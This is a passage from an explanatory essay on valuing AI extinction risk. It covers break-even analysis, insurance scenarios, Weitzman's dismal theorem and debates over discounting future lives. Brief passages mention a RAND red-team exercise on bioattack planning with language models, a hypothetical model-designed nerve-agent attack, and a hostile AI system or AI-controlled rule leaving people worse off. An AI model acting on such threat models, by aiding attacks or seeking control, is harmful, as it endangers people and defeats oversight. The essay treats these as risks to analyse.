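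Some people have firm views on policy without offering a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A government might reasonably consider that result, but it can't put the result into a cost-benefit formula.

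### How much a safeguard helps

Even if everyone agreed on the risk, analysts would still need to know how much a particular safeguard lowers it, and they have hardly any forecasts of this, let alone data. The panel's two cases come closest, with median forecasts for 2100 that differ by 8 percentage points. But the panel compared two imagined worlds and did not estimate whether any law or research programme could move us from one to the other. Williams's 70 percent assumes no regulation, and Klainerman gives no matching figure for a world with regulation.

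Researchers can measure some of the early steps towards a disaster. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise at RAND, a research institute, in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks. Access to a language model made little difference to the plans. Models have improved greatly since, and a similar exercise today could test whether a safeguard makes such plans worse, but not how often a good plan would end in extinction.

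An invented example shows how much remains to be guessed. Suppose the total risk of extinction from AI is 1 percent and a tenth of it comes from people who use AI to design a pathogen. A filter stops 90 percent of their attempts, and half of the people it stops find no other way. The filter then lowers the risk by:

1% × 1/10 × 90% × 1/2 = 0.045 percentage points

Of the four numbers, only the 90 percent could come from a test. If each of the other three is ten times too high, the true reduction in risk is a thousand times smaller than the estimate.

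A safeguard could raise the risk, for instance if a dangerous model passes a weak safety test and its developer releases it with more confidence. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that new safety practices for advanced AI often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

### Break-even analysis

Analysts who cannot estimate a benefit can still work out how large it would have to be. Break-even analysis divides the cost of a measure by the value of complete success. For a $1 billion safeguard, with all American lives valued at $3.4 quadrillion:

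$1 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = 0.0000003, or 3 in 10 million

If the safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by that much, it prevents about 100 expected American deaths, and its benefits cover its cost. The change in each person's risk is small enough for the ordinary VSL to apply.

No study could detect the effect of a safeguard that lowers extinction risk by about 0.00003 percentage points. If the risk without the safeguard were 1 percent, a conventional trial would need nearly 2 trillion worlds with the safeguard and as many without it. Surveys couldn't detect the effect either, because the gap between the 5 and 10 percent medians among AI researchers is about 170,000 times larger.

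More expensive programmes have to achieve more:

| Cost | Cut in risk needed | Share of a 3% risk | Share of a 0.38% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.008% |
| $100 billion | 3 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| $1 trillion | 3 in 10,000 | 1% | 8% |
| $10 trillion | 3 in 1,000 | 10% | 77% |

If the safeguard costs $1 billion, it hardly matters whether the experts' or the superforecasters' estimate of the risk is right. Rejecting it on cost-benefit grounds would require confidence that it would remove less than a ten-thousandth of the risk, and few people have grounds for such confidence about untried research. The choice of estimate does matter at $10 trillion, where a programme that removed a third of the risk would easily pay for itself on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

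Almost any proposal can claim a reduction in risk large enough to justify spending $1 billion. An advertising campaign urging programmers to be careful might lower the risk of extinction by 3 in 10 million, and nobody could show that it wouldn't. Requiring the reductions claimed for all programmes to add up to no more than the total risk would rule out very little, because removing a 1 percent risk is worth $34 trillion by the same arithmetic, enough to justify 34,000 such campaigns at $1 billion each.

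Break-even analysis also assumes that a measure does no harm. One group might ask for $1 billion to keep a cautious AI developer ahead of its rivals, while another asks for $1 billion to slow the same developer down. Each can describe how its plan would lower the risk by 3 in 10 million, so both plans pass. But if one plan lowers the risk, the other probably raises it, by an amount that could easily exceed the break-even figure.

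Break-even analysis is therefore a good answer to the claim that no spending on AI safety could be worth its cost, but it is a poor way to choose which programmes to fund. That choice depends on whether a programme is more likely to help than to harm, and whether the money would do more elsewhere. A government can compare two safety programmes on both points without a VSL.

### Scenarios for insurers to price

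Carpenter and colleagues propose a process called dark speculation, which breaks one large guess into many smaller ones. A team writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency combines their estimates with what it knows about past disasters, publishes the result and commissions another scenario. If the underwriters expect an event once in 500 years and put the losses at $20 billion, the event adds $40 million a year to the total expected loss.

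The precedent is an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to work out their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the instructions give the wind speed and direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an equivalent for AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and contaminates twenty New York subway cars.

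Keeping the writers and underwriters apart helps because an underwriter can judge a frightening story very improbable. A detailed scenario also shows where someone could intervene, for example by watching for suspicious requests to the model or checking laboratories for the ingredients. Underwriters could then estimate the expected loss with and without that precaution. Their estimates would still be judgements, but they would address a particular safeguard and give reasons that others could criticise.

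The method is much weaker for extinction. Insurers in the terrorism programme are mainly asked to estimate how large their losses would be, whereas with extinction the death toll is known and the probability is missing. Underwriters normally estimate probabilities from past claims, but extinction would leave no one to make a claim. The probability also depends on how broadly the underwriters define each scenario. An attack on a particular street corner on a particular morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, so each scenario has to represent a whole class of similar events.

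Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without an actual catastrophe the estimates have no "reality check". Their mathematical model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, but underwriters who have read the same alarming or reassuring literature may all err in the same direction. It also assumes that the average loss is finite, which may be false if nobody knows how likely the most extreme outcomes are. And the total leaves out every catastrophe that nobody has thought of. A hostile AI system might choose one of those, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

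## Fat-tailed uncertainty and the dismal theorem

An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose a loss of $2 million has a probability of 1/2, a loss of $4 million 1/4, a loss of $8 million 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit, and an analyst has no finite figure to compare with the cost of a safeguard. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about the climate can have a similar effect, a result he called the dismal theorem. He was writing about global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other dangers of perhaps comparable size.

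### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, probabilities fall at least as fast as an exponential, so each further step of the same size divides them by at least the same factor. In a fat tail they fall more slowly. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares one distribution of each kind for the rise in global temperature. He chose them so that both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C of warming:

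| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 15°C | 0.055% | 2.5% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Every extra 5 degrees divides the probability by about 12 in the thin tail, while going from 10 to 20 degrees in the fat tail divides it by only 2.4. At 20 degrees the two probabilities differ by a factor of almost 400, and Pindyck knows of no data that could show which distribution is right.

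A fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss infinite. That depends on whether the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks.

### How an unknown variance makes the sum infinite

Weitzman's model has two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 today and *C* at the later date, after subtracting all damage from climate change. He starts with the standard utility function, in which relative risk aversion (η) is constant:

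*u*(*C*) = *C*<sup>1−η</sup> ÷ (1 − η)

The value of a little extra consumption, its marginal utility, is then *C*<sup>−η</sup>. As consumption approaches zero, that value rises without limit.

Weitzman asks how much people today should give up, per unit, to provide a little more consumption that is certain to arrive at the later date. Leaving out discounting, the answer is the expected value of *C*<sup>−η</sup>. He works with the logarithm of consumption, *Y* = ln *C*, which turns *C*<sup>−η</sup> into *e*<sup>−η*Y*</sup>. If *Y* has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the expected value is:

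E[*e*<sup>−η*Y*</sup>] = *e*<sup>−ημ + η²*s*²/2</sup>

This is finite, but it rises fast with *s*. With η at 2 and μ at 0, it is *e*², or about 7.4, when *s* is 1, about 3,000 when *s* is 2, and about 66 million when *s* is 3.

Nobody knows *s*, so people must estimate it from limited evidence. Weitzman uses Bayesian statistics. He starts with a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs before any data arrive, and updates it with each observation. He treats an observation as something like the finding of one scientific or economic study. His prior is proportional to *s*<sup>−*k*</sup>, a form that does not depend on the unit of measurement. After *n* observations, the probability density of very large values of *s* falls roughly as *s*<sup>−(*n*+*k*)</sup>.

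The density falls too slowly to offset the growth in the value of future consumption, so averaging over all possible values of *s* gives no finite answer. For example, with ten observations that have a variance of 1, and with *k* also equal to 1, going from an *s* of 2 to an *s* of 4 divides the density by about 800 but multiplies the value of future consumption by about 26 billion.

The same thing happens in the distribution of consumption itself. Averaging many bell curves of different widths produces a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. With *v* for the variance of the observations, its density is proportional to:

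[1 + (*Y* − μ)² ÷ (*nv*)]<sup>−(*n*+*k*)/2</sup>

Far from the centre, this falls as a power of the distance, while marginal utility rises exponentially. Multiplying the density of each outcome by marginal utility there gives these results for the ten observations:

| *Y* | Consumption left | Normal, *s* known to be 1 | Student-t, *s* unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 14% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 8.7 |
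| −10 | 0.005% | less than a trillionth | 350 |
| −20 | 0.0000002% | effectively zero | 120 million |

Under the normal distribution, the worst outcomes are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the sum, but under the Student-t distribution they add more the worse they get, so the sum is infinite. This happens because the Student-t probabilities shrink only as a power law, while the values they multiply grow exponentially. With more observations, the growth begins further into the tail, but no finite number of observations prevents it.

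The econometrician John Geweke published this example in 2001, as Weitzman acknowledges. Weitzman generalised it and applied it to catastrophes. He shows that the result does not require a bell curve. Even a uniform distribution, which has no tails, produces it if nobody knows how wide the distribution is.

### A floor under consumption

The infinite sum in the example depends on people who live on almost nothing. For the average American, 0.005 percent of a year's consumption is about $2.80. People would die long before their consumption fell that low, so Weitzman sets a floor, *D*, below which life ends.

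To choose the floor, he uses a number similar to the VSL. He calls it λ, the rate at which a society would exchange consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction, as a multiple of consumption. He sets the utility of death at zero and works out which floor matches a given λ:

*D* = [1 + (η − 1)λ]<sup>−1/(η−1)</sup>

When η = 2, this equals 1/(1 + λ). A higher value of life therefore lowers the floor, because people who would pay more to avoid death would also accept deeper poverty before preferring to die.

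Under the dismal theorem, for any fixed, finite number of observations and any fixed *k*, the expected value of a sure unit of future consumption grows without bound as λ increases. The theorem assumes that relative risk aversion stays above some positive number however poor people become. It also assumes that the scale of the uncertainty is unknown, and that people's prior neither rules out very large scales nor makes their probability fall faster than every power law. The discount rate does not affect the limit, because an infinite amount multiplied by any fixed discount factor is still infinite.

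For any particular λ, the answer is finite. Adding the floor to the same ten-observation example gives the following values for one sure unit of future consumption:

| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | *s* known to be 1 | *s* unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.5% | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 7.4 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.4 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 7.4 | 380 |
| No limit | 0 | 7.4 | Infinite |

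Any floor at or below 1 percent gives the same answer if people know *s*, but the floor determines the answer if they don't. Weitzman's remedy makes the price of a life the most important number in the calculation, whereas the theorem seemed to make it irrelevant by producing an infinite loss at any price.

Weitzman thinks the ordinary VSL is about 100 times consumption per person, and that the right λ for the end of civilisation is presumably much higher. In one of his illustrations, with λ at 1,000, society would give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With λ at 100, the same formula gives 33 percent.

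His choice of 100 is hard to justify for a lasting collapse, because it compares the VSL with a single year's consumption. A person might endure one year on 1 percent of normal income to reach the good years that follow, but we can infer little from that about whether they would accept such poverty for life. Measured against a lifetime's consumption, the VSL is closer to the ratio of 7 that Martin and Pindyck used for pandemics. The fat tail hardly matters at that ratio, as the table's first row shows. Weitzman could answer that civilisation is worth far more than the lives of its present members. He may be right, but then the large figures come from that judgement at least as much as from the statistics.

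### How special the conditions are

The economist William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of climate economics, accepts that the theorem's point is important. But he concludes in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version in which the fat tail applies to consumption itself and not to its logarithm. Suppose the probability that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its normal level is proportional to *c*<sup>*a*</sup>. Each time *c* halves, the probability falls by a factor of 2<sup>*a*</sup> and marginal utility rises by a factor of 2<sup>η</sup>. If η is below *a*, the probability falls faster than marginal utility rises, and expected marginal utility is finite.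 If η is at least *a*, expected marginal utility is infinite. A fat tail therefore produces an infinite expected value only if people are sufficiently averse to risk.

Nordhaus estimated the exponent *a* from declines in output per person over ten-year periods, using data for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of cases and by more than half in 1.1 percent. His estimate of *a* was 4.2 across all these disasters, 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent, and 2.3 for the 30 largest disasters. Taking 3 as a round figure, he concluded that the expected value would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considers higher than people's observed aversion to risk.

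That threshold is too high by one. Nordhaus's rule of adding 1 is correct for the exponent of a probability density, but he estimated the exponent of the cumulative probability, which is itself the threshold. With *a* at 3, an η of 3 is enough to make the result infinite, and with the estimates for the worst disasters, an η of about 2.3 is enough. Economists commonly use values in that range, so his data do not rule out an infinite result. The data are weak evidence either way, because the most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia, and even there people survived and had neighbours who could help them.

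Nordhaus's criticism of the utility function is stronger. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of reducing everyone's consumption to zero, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With η above 1, the standard function implies that humanity should pay, even if the chance were a trillion times smaller. No government behaves like this, and nobody seriously thinks it should.

He also points out that Weitzman's theorem does not include policy choices. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect the choice between two defence programmes, however much damage they would do. But if two policies each leave some chance of an infinite loss, expected utility cannot rank them, even if one makes the disaster a thousand times less likely. A country that slows AI development and a country that speeds it up could each claim that the other's plan has an infinite expected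 loss.

Nordhaus also argues that scientific evidence can limit the uncertainty. He uses 400,000 years of ice-core records to derive an upper bound of about 12°C on the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, which would cut off the tail. Weitzman had anticipated this reply, writing that even if temperature has a limit, nobody knows how much harm the highest temperatures would do, so the loss of welfare remains open-ended for practical purposes.

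### Weitzman's answer to his critics

Weitzman replied at once in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) and at greater length in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011). In the later paper, he calls infinity "a side show" and says that he cares far more about the basic idea than about its mathematical form. Anyone can remove the infinity by cutting off a distribution or changing a utility function, but he argues that the answer then depends on the cutoff or function they choose.

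Weitzman compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for the eventual warming if greenhouse gases stabilise at the equivalent of 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 2.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is 0.83 percent under the fat-tailed distribution and about 1 in 10 billion under the thin-tailed one. He supposes for the sake of argument that 10°C would mean the death of humanity. At a VSL of $10 million, removing that risk would then be worth $83,000 per person under the fat-tailed distribution and a tenth of a cent under the thin-tailed one.

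He adds that someone who finds the two distributions equally believable should not treat them equally. In this example, their average is about $41,500, which is half the fat-tailed figure and tens of millions of times the thin-tailed one. He compares the choice to one in which two equally credible advisers disagree about whether a house needs fire insurance, which few owners would decide by tossing a coin.

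This is good advice when both distributions have some scientific support. Otherwise, it gives too much influence to whoever proposes the most frightening model. A critic could suggest an even fatter tail, which would dominate the result even with a weight of 1 percent. Weitzman's argument shows that analysts should not ignore the tail, but they can't use it to determine how fat the tail is.

### Putting a limit on utility

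Pindyck rejects the assumption that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Zero consumption usually means death, so an extra unit should then be extremely valuable, perhaps worth as much as the VSL or a large multiple of it, but its value would still be finite. If marginal utility stops rising at some point as consumption falls, its expected value is finite for any distribution, even a fat-tailed one.

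He shows this with a simple model in which warming of *T* degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + *T*). With η at 2 and no limit on marginal utility, expected marginal utility is 13 for the thin-tailed distribution in his temperature table and infinite for the fat-tailed one. If marginal utility stops rising once consumption has fallen to 17 percent of normal, his formulas give about 10.4 for the thin-tailed distribution and 7.9 for the fat-tailed one. The thin-tailed figure is higher because that distribution makes moderately severe warming more likely, and under this limit extreme warming counts for little more than moderately severe warming.

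A government can therefore have good reason to act on a thin-tailed risk. Pindyck says the case for action requires only a significant probability of disaster and a large benefit from averting it. Raising the average warming in his thin-tailed distribution from 2 to 3 degrees makes it more worrying than the fat-tailed one, even if marginal utility keeps rising until consumption falls to 6 percent of normal. Expected marginal utility is then about 24 for the thin-tailed distribution and 17 for the fat-tailed one.

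Pindyck has shown that a limit makes the answer finite, but the same formulas also support Weitzman, who showed that the answer then depends on where the limit is. When the limit applies only below 1 percent of normal consumption, the thin-tailed figure is still 13, but the fat-tailed figure is 63. It rises to 298 when the limit applies only below 0.1 percent. In Pindyck's model, consumption would fall to 1 percent of normal only with 99 degrees of warming, so these figures show how the arithmetic works, not what the climate is likely to do.

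Kenneth Arrow had made a more general case for bounded utility in the 1960s. If utility is unbounded, there are gambles like the one at the start of this section, in which the harm doubles each time the probability halves. The expected utility of such a gamble is infinite, so people cannot rank it against other gambles whose expected utility is also infinite. Arrow concluded that anyone who can consistently compare all possible gambles must have a utility function that is bounded above and below.

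Evidence about how people behave cannot settle whether such a bound exists. For example, the utility functions −1/*C* and −1/(*C* + 0.01) have marginal utilities of 1 and 0.98 at normal consumption (*C* = 1), and 4 and 3.84 at half of normal consumption. No survey or study of financial markets is precise enough to tell them apart. Yet at zero consumption, marginal utility is infinite with the first function and 10,000 with the second. The theorem does not apply to the second function because its relative risk aversion falls towards zero as people become destitute. Economists usually choose the first because it makes the mathematics easy, which is a poor reason to rely on it when deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

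### An infinite price for the first unit

The dismal theorem is about the value of one small addition to future consumption, not how much society should spend. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that the best amount to spend on protection is finite wherever Weitzman's measure applies, even though the first unit may seem worth an infinite sacrifice.

For example, suppose that people consume 1 today and will consume 1 in the future, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will have nothing. With η at 2, saving even a tiny amount is infinitely valuable, because it might be all they have. But once they have saved 3 percent of today's consumption, they will always have at least that much, and the value of saving more is modest. Without interest or discounting, the best amount to save is about 2.9 percent. If the chance of having nothing is one in a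 million, it is about 0.6 percent.

Martin and Pindyck's measure of willingness to pay also stays finite, since nobody can give up more than all their consumption. Weitzman says that his theorem does not mean society should spend everything it has on the climate.

The savings example works only if the savings survive the disaster. If a catastrophe can destroy both the harvest and the grain stores, people may end up with nothing however much they saved, and marginal utility again has no limit. Horowitz and Lange's point is therefore strongest for protection that is sure to work, such as a well-guarded food reserve, and weaker for measures that might fail when people most need them.

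### What happens when the loss is extinction

Human extinction from AI either happens or does not, which makes it simpler than the problem Weitzman describes. If extinction has probability *p* and avoiding it has value *V*, the expected loss is *pV*. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the expected loss cannot exceed *V*, so it cannot diverge if *V* is finite.

Uncertainty about *p* does not change this. The unknown *s* causes trouble in Weitzman's model because it has no upper limit and the loss grows extremely fast as it increases. But *p* is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the expected loss rises only in proportion to it. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent can use the average, 5.05 percent.

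The number of deaths also has an upper limit. The British criterion line, *F* = 0.01/*N*, has a fat tail. A system that lies exactly on it for accidents of up to 1,000 deaths causes 0.075 expected deaths a year, and extending the line to 8 billion deaths raises that figure to only about 0.23. Without a limit on the number of deaths, the expected number would be infinite.

Extinction also differs from the event that makes Weitzman's sum grow without limit, in which people survive with almost nothing. He measures how much an extra unit of consumption would be worth to those people. After extinction nobody could use the extra unit, so it would be worth nothing. The theorem therefore gives a reason to leave supplies for desperate survivors, but it does not show how much to spend on preventing extinction.

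Weitzman's floor is still useful, because it depends on how bad it is to die. For the person in the earlier worked example, with lifetime wealth of $1.5 million and η at 2, these are the largest shares of that wealth worth paying to remove a risk of extinction:

| Value of avoiding extinction, per person | 0.1% risk | 1% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.7% | 6.3% | 40% |
| $100 million | 6.3% | 40% | 87% |
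| $1 billion | 40% | 87% | 99% |

A tenfold error in the value changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the probability. The first row uses an ordinary VSL, but the other two rest on a judgement that the end of humanity is worse than the sum of everyone's deaths, and no market or survey shows how much worse. Researchers have argued at length about whether the risk from AI is closer to 0.4 or 3 percent, but the choice between $10 million and $100 million would change the result slightly more.

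Analysts can handle this kind of sensitivity by reporting the whole table. It is less tidy than a single number, but it shows which decisions depend on the floor. A $1 billion research programme needs only a minute reduction in risk to pass a cost-benefit test at any of these values, while a programme that costs a third of world consumption would pass in some cells and fail in others. In 2011 Weitzman recommended much the same approach for climate change, asking economists to present their best calculations under many assumptions about extremes.

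### Where the theorem does apply

The dismal theorem is relevant to AI if the possible losses have no obvious limit and somebody survives to suffer them. Advanced AI might leave people alive but permanently poor, or under the control of systems or rulers that make their lives worse than death. Weitzman's floor does not cover the second case, because he assumes that death is the worst outcome. If nobody knows how bad such lives could be, and there are no past cases to learn from, the scale of the harm is as open-ended as his *s*. Even then, the number of people and the length of their lives put some limit on the total, so an infinite result would require suffering of unlimited intensity or duration.

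Weitzman suggested judging each danger by how much people already know about it. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. He also worried less about genetically modified crops, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen through natural selection and few have done well in the wild. There is no similar evidence about AI, since as far as anyone knows, no earlier species has built machines more capable than itself, and nothing comparable has happened in nature. By that standard AI belongs with climate change among the poorly understood dangers, although in 2009 Weitzman felt that none of the others was nearly as critical as climate change.

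Weitzman also considered whether people could wait, learn how bad the problem was, and change course. He thought this would be difficult for the climate, because if emissions stopped completely, about 70 percent of the extra carbon dioxide would remain in the air after a hundred years and about 40 percent after a thousand. For AI, waiting will help if small accidents reveal the size of the danger while people can still switch systems off, since new observations will then thin the tail before the worst can happen, but it will not help if the first clear evidence is an irreversible disaster.

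Economists still disagree about whether expected values are useful for such problems. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 article by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argued that cost-benefit analysis based on expected values is not sufficient for catastrophic climate risks, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025). The 2025 article nevertheless uses expected values to estimate the benefit of halving all catastrophic risks that are not purely natural, including those from AI, over the next hundred years. This benefit is finite but very large, and it rises with the assumed rate of economic growth and falls with the discount rate.

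That calculation gives future generations the same weight as people alive today and covers around two million years. It also excludes any large population growth from settling space. Without such restrictions, the number of possible future people has no known upper limit, so the value of avoiding extinction could have a fat tail of its own. The expected loss would then be finite only if the analyst limited how many future lives to count or how much weight to give them.

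## Whose lives the calculation counts

Economists estimate the VSL from what living people will pay for their own safety. It leaves out people who will never be born, since they earn no wages and answer no surveys. American agencies base their figures on American workers and usually count American deaths, which leaves out most foreigners. The VSL also omits whatever people value in humanity's survival beyond their own lives, such as the hope that someone will build on their work. These omissions don't matter much when valuing a guardrail, because human history will continue with or without it, but each could change the estimated value of preventing extinction many times over.

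### A war that kills 99 percent

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills 80 million more. An analyst who counts only deaths will conclude that the smaller war is nearly as bad as the larger one. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion more years, so extinction could cut off almost all of human history.

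Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, break arguments of this kind into premises. Parfit's comparison depends on three of them:

1. Every additional good life makes the world better by the same amount, whenever the person lives.
2. If humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive now, and their lives will be good on average.
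3. After any disaster short of extinction, the population eventually recovers.

Suppose 100 million people are born each year for the next million years, enough to keep the population at 8 billion if everyone lives to 80. That makes 100 trillion future lives. The larger war prevents all of them, while the smaller war only reduces births until the population recovers. On these premises, killing the last 80 million people does thousands of times as much harm as killing the first 7.92 billion.

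Alexandrie and Eden dispute the third premise. In the Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, the survivors have plenty of land and their numbers recover. But in the Barro-Becker model, which economists use to study modern birth rates, parents respond to wages and wealth. If a disaster destroys people and all other means of production in the same proportion, wages stay the same and so do family sizes. The population then remains 99 percent smaller than it would have been, so the smaller war destroys 99 percent of future lives too, and extinction would again be only slightly worse.

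Alexandrie and Eden advise considerable caution about their estimates, which depend on conditions staying stable far into the future. A war would not destroy 99 percent of the land, and family sizes could easily change over thousands of years. Even so, the argument requires a good chance of recovery, and nobody has seen a modern society recover from such a loss.

Most people do not share Parfit's ranking until someone draws their attention to the future. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study in which 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers prompted respondents to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Answers to a survey of what people would pay to prevent extinction would probably depend just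 as much on its wording.

### Nobody there to be harmed

Some philosophers reject the first premise. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists does not miss being alive. Extinction would then be terrible because it kills everyone, but not because it prevents further births. On this view, the larger war is worse than the smaller one by 80 million deaths, as the ordinary calculation implies.

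This view still supports spending on safety. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counted only the 7.6 billion people then alive, who had an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 and a $1 billion project that lowers it by a hundredth, though the size of that reduction is untested. On these figures, the project would save about 247,000 years of life at roughly $4,000 each. Once he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the average cost was $9,200 per year of life. That is good value by the standards of healthcare in rich countries, though worse than the best global health programmes.

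Person-affecting views have trouble with harms in the distant future. If someone plants a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years, it has no victims on a view that counts only people alive now. Lewis describes another version that counts everyone who will exist whatever people do today. But as Shulman replied, small events change who meets whom and when they conceive, so almost nobody alive in 1,000 years will meet that condition. The bomb's victims might never have been born if nobody had planted it, so it is hard to say that the bomb made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

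Adding up all good lives has its own problem. It implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with superb lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and wrote that he had failed to find a theory that avoids both problems.

### What discounting does to future lives

Economists can discount future lives as they discount money, which gives future people some weight without letting them dominate the result. At a discount rate *r*, a benefit of 1 a year forever has a present value of 1/*r*. The judge Richard Posner explains in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) that a rate of 1 percent is equivalent to counting the next 100 years in full and ignoring everything later. At 4 percent, the equivalent cutoff is 25 years.

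The same formula shows how much 100 million births a year would add to the loss from extinction:

| Discount rate | Future births count as | Lives in 500 years that equal one today |
|---|---|---|
| None, for a million years | 100 trillion | 1 |
| 1% | 10 billion | 145 |
| 3% | 3.3 billion | 2.6 million |
| 5% | 2 billion | 39 billion |

With 8 billion people alive, future births more than double the loss at 1 percent but add only a quarter at 5 percent.

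Even a low discount rate overturns Parfit's ranking. Suppose that after the smaller war the population grows steadily back to 8 billion over 200 years, with births in proportion to its size. At 1 percent, those births and all later ones count as about 2.3 billion lives instead of 10 billion. The loss from the smaller war is then about 15.6 billion lives, counting deaths and missing births, and killing the survivors too adds another 2.4 billion. Parfit's ranking holds only at rates below about 0.3 percent.

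The usual discount rates are hard to defend for lives, as Heinzerling argued about cancer rules. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, notes in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that at 5 percent, the life of Christopher Columbus is worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people today. Alexandrie and Eden point out that expected income growth is a reason to discount future consumption but not future welfare. Yet even the 0.5 percent that British officials allowed for wanting well-being sooner overturns Parfit's ranking in this example.

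Posner thinks people care about the future somewhat more than a 1 percent discount rate implies. He remarks that we are grateful the Romans did not exterminate humanity out of chagrin at the collapse of their empire. He adds that a catastrophe could leave later generations poorer than us, which might even justify a negative rate.

### Posner's and Matheny's figures

Posner's 2004 book contains a much lower value for preventing extinction than the $336 quadrillion he proposed for the year 2100. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, explains how he reached it:

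6 billion deaths × 2 for future lives × $50,000 = $600 trillion

The doubling means that all future people together count for as much as the people alive at the time. A 1 percent discount rate would give a similar result, but Posner did not derive the doubling from one. He arrived at $50,000 per life by cutting the conventional value about a hundredfold for risks below 1 in a million. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. The amount people pay to avoid a risk already falls in proportion to the risk, and that is no reason to lower the value per life as well.

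The cut leads to the absurd result that killing a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as killing everyone. For a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, Posner valued each life at $2 million, because the yearly probability of an impact was about 1 in 250,000. The total comes to $3 quadrillion.

Doubling the cost of extinction to account for future lives can change whether a project's benefits exceed its costs. Posner considered an American particle accelerator that some people feared might, in theory, convert the Earth into a small, dense sphere. He guessed that the chance was 1 in 10 million a year, which gives an expected cost of $60 million a year if extinction is valued at $600 trillion. By Parson's account, the accelerator had a net benefit of about $400 million over ten years before the risk was included, and a net cost of $100 million afterward. If Posner had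 counted only living people, the expected cost of the risk would have been half as large, and the accelerator would still have had a net benefit. But both the probability and the benefits were guesses, and using an ordinary VSL would have increased the cost of the risk far more than the doubling did.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, treats the value of preventing extinction as the value of all future human lives, so even a very small reduction in risk can be worth a great deal. But he also calculated that ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only one generation left, according to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020).

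RealClearScience contrasts this with a calculation it attributes to a writer named Walsh, who valued all present and future lives at $50,000 each. The total is $150 quintillion, which implies 3 quadrillion people. On that basis, the world should spend up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times its annual economic output. Walsh and Posner use the same value per life, so their results differ only because they count different numbers of people.

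### What voters would accept

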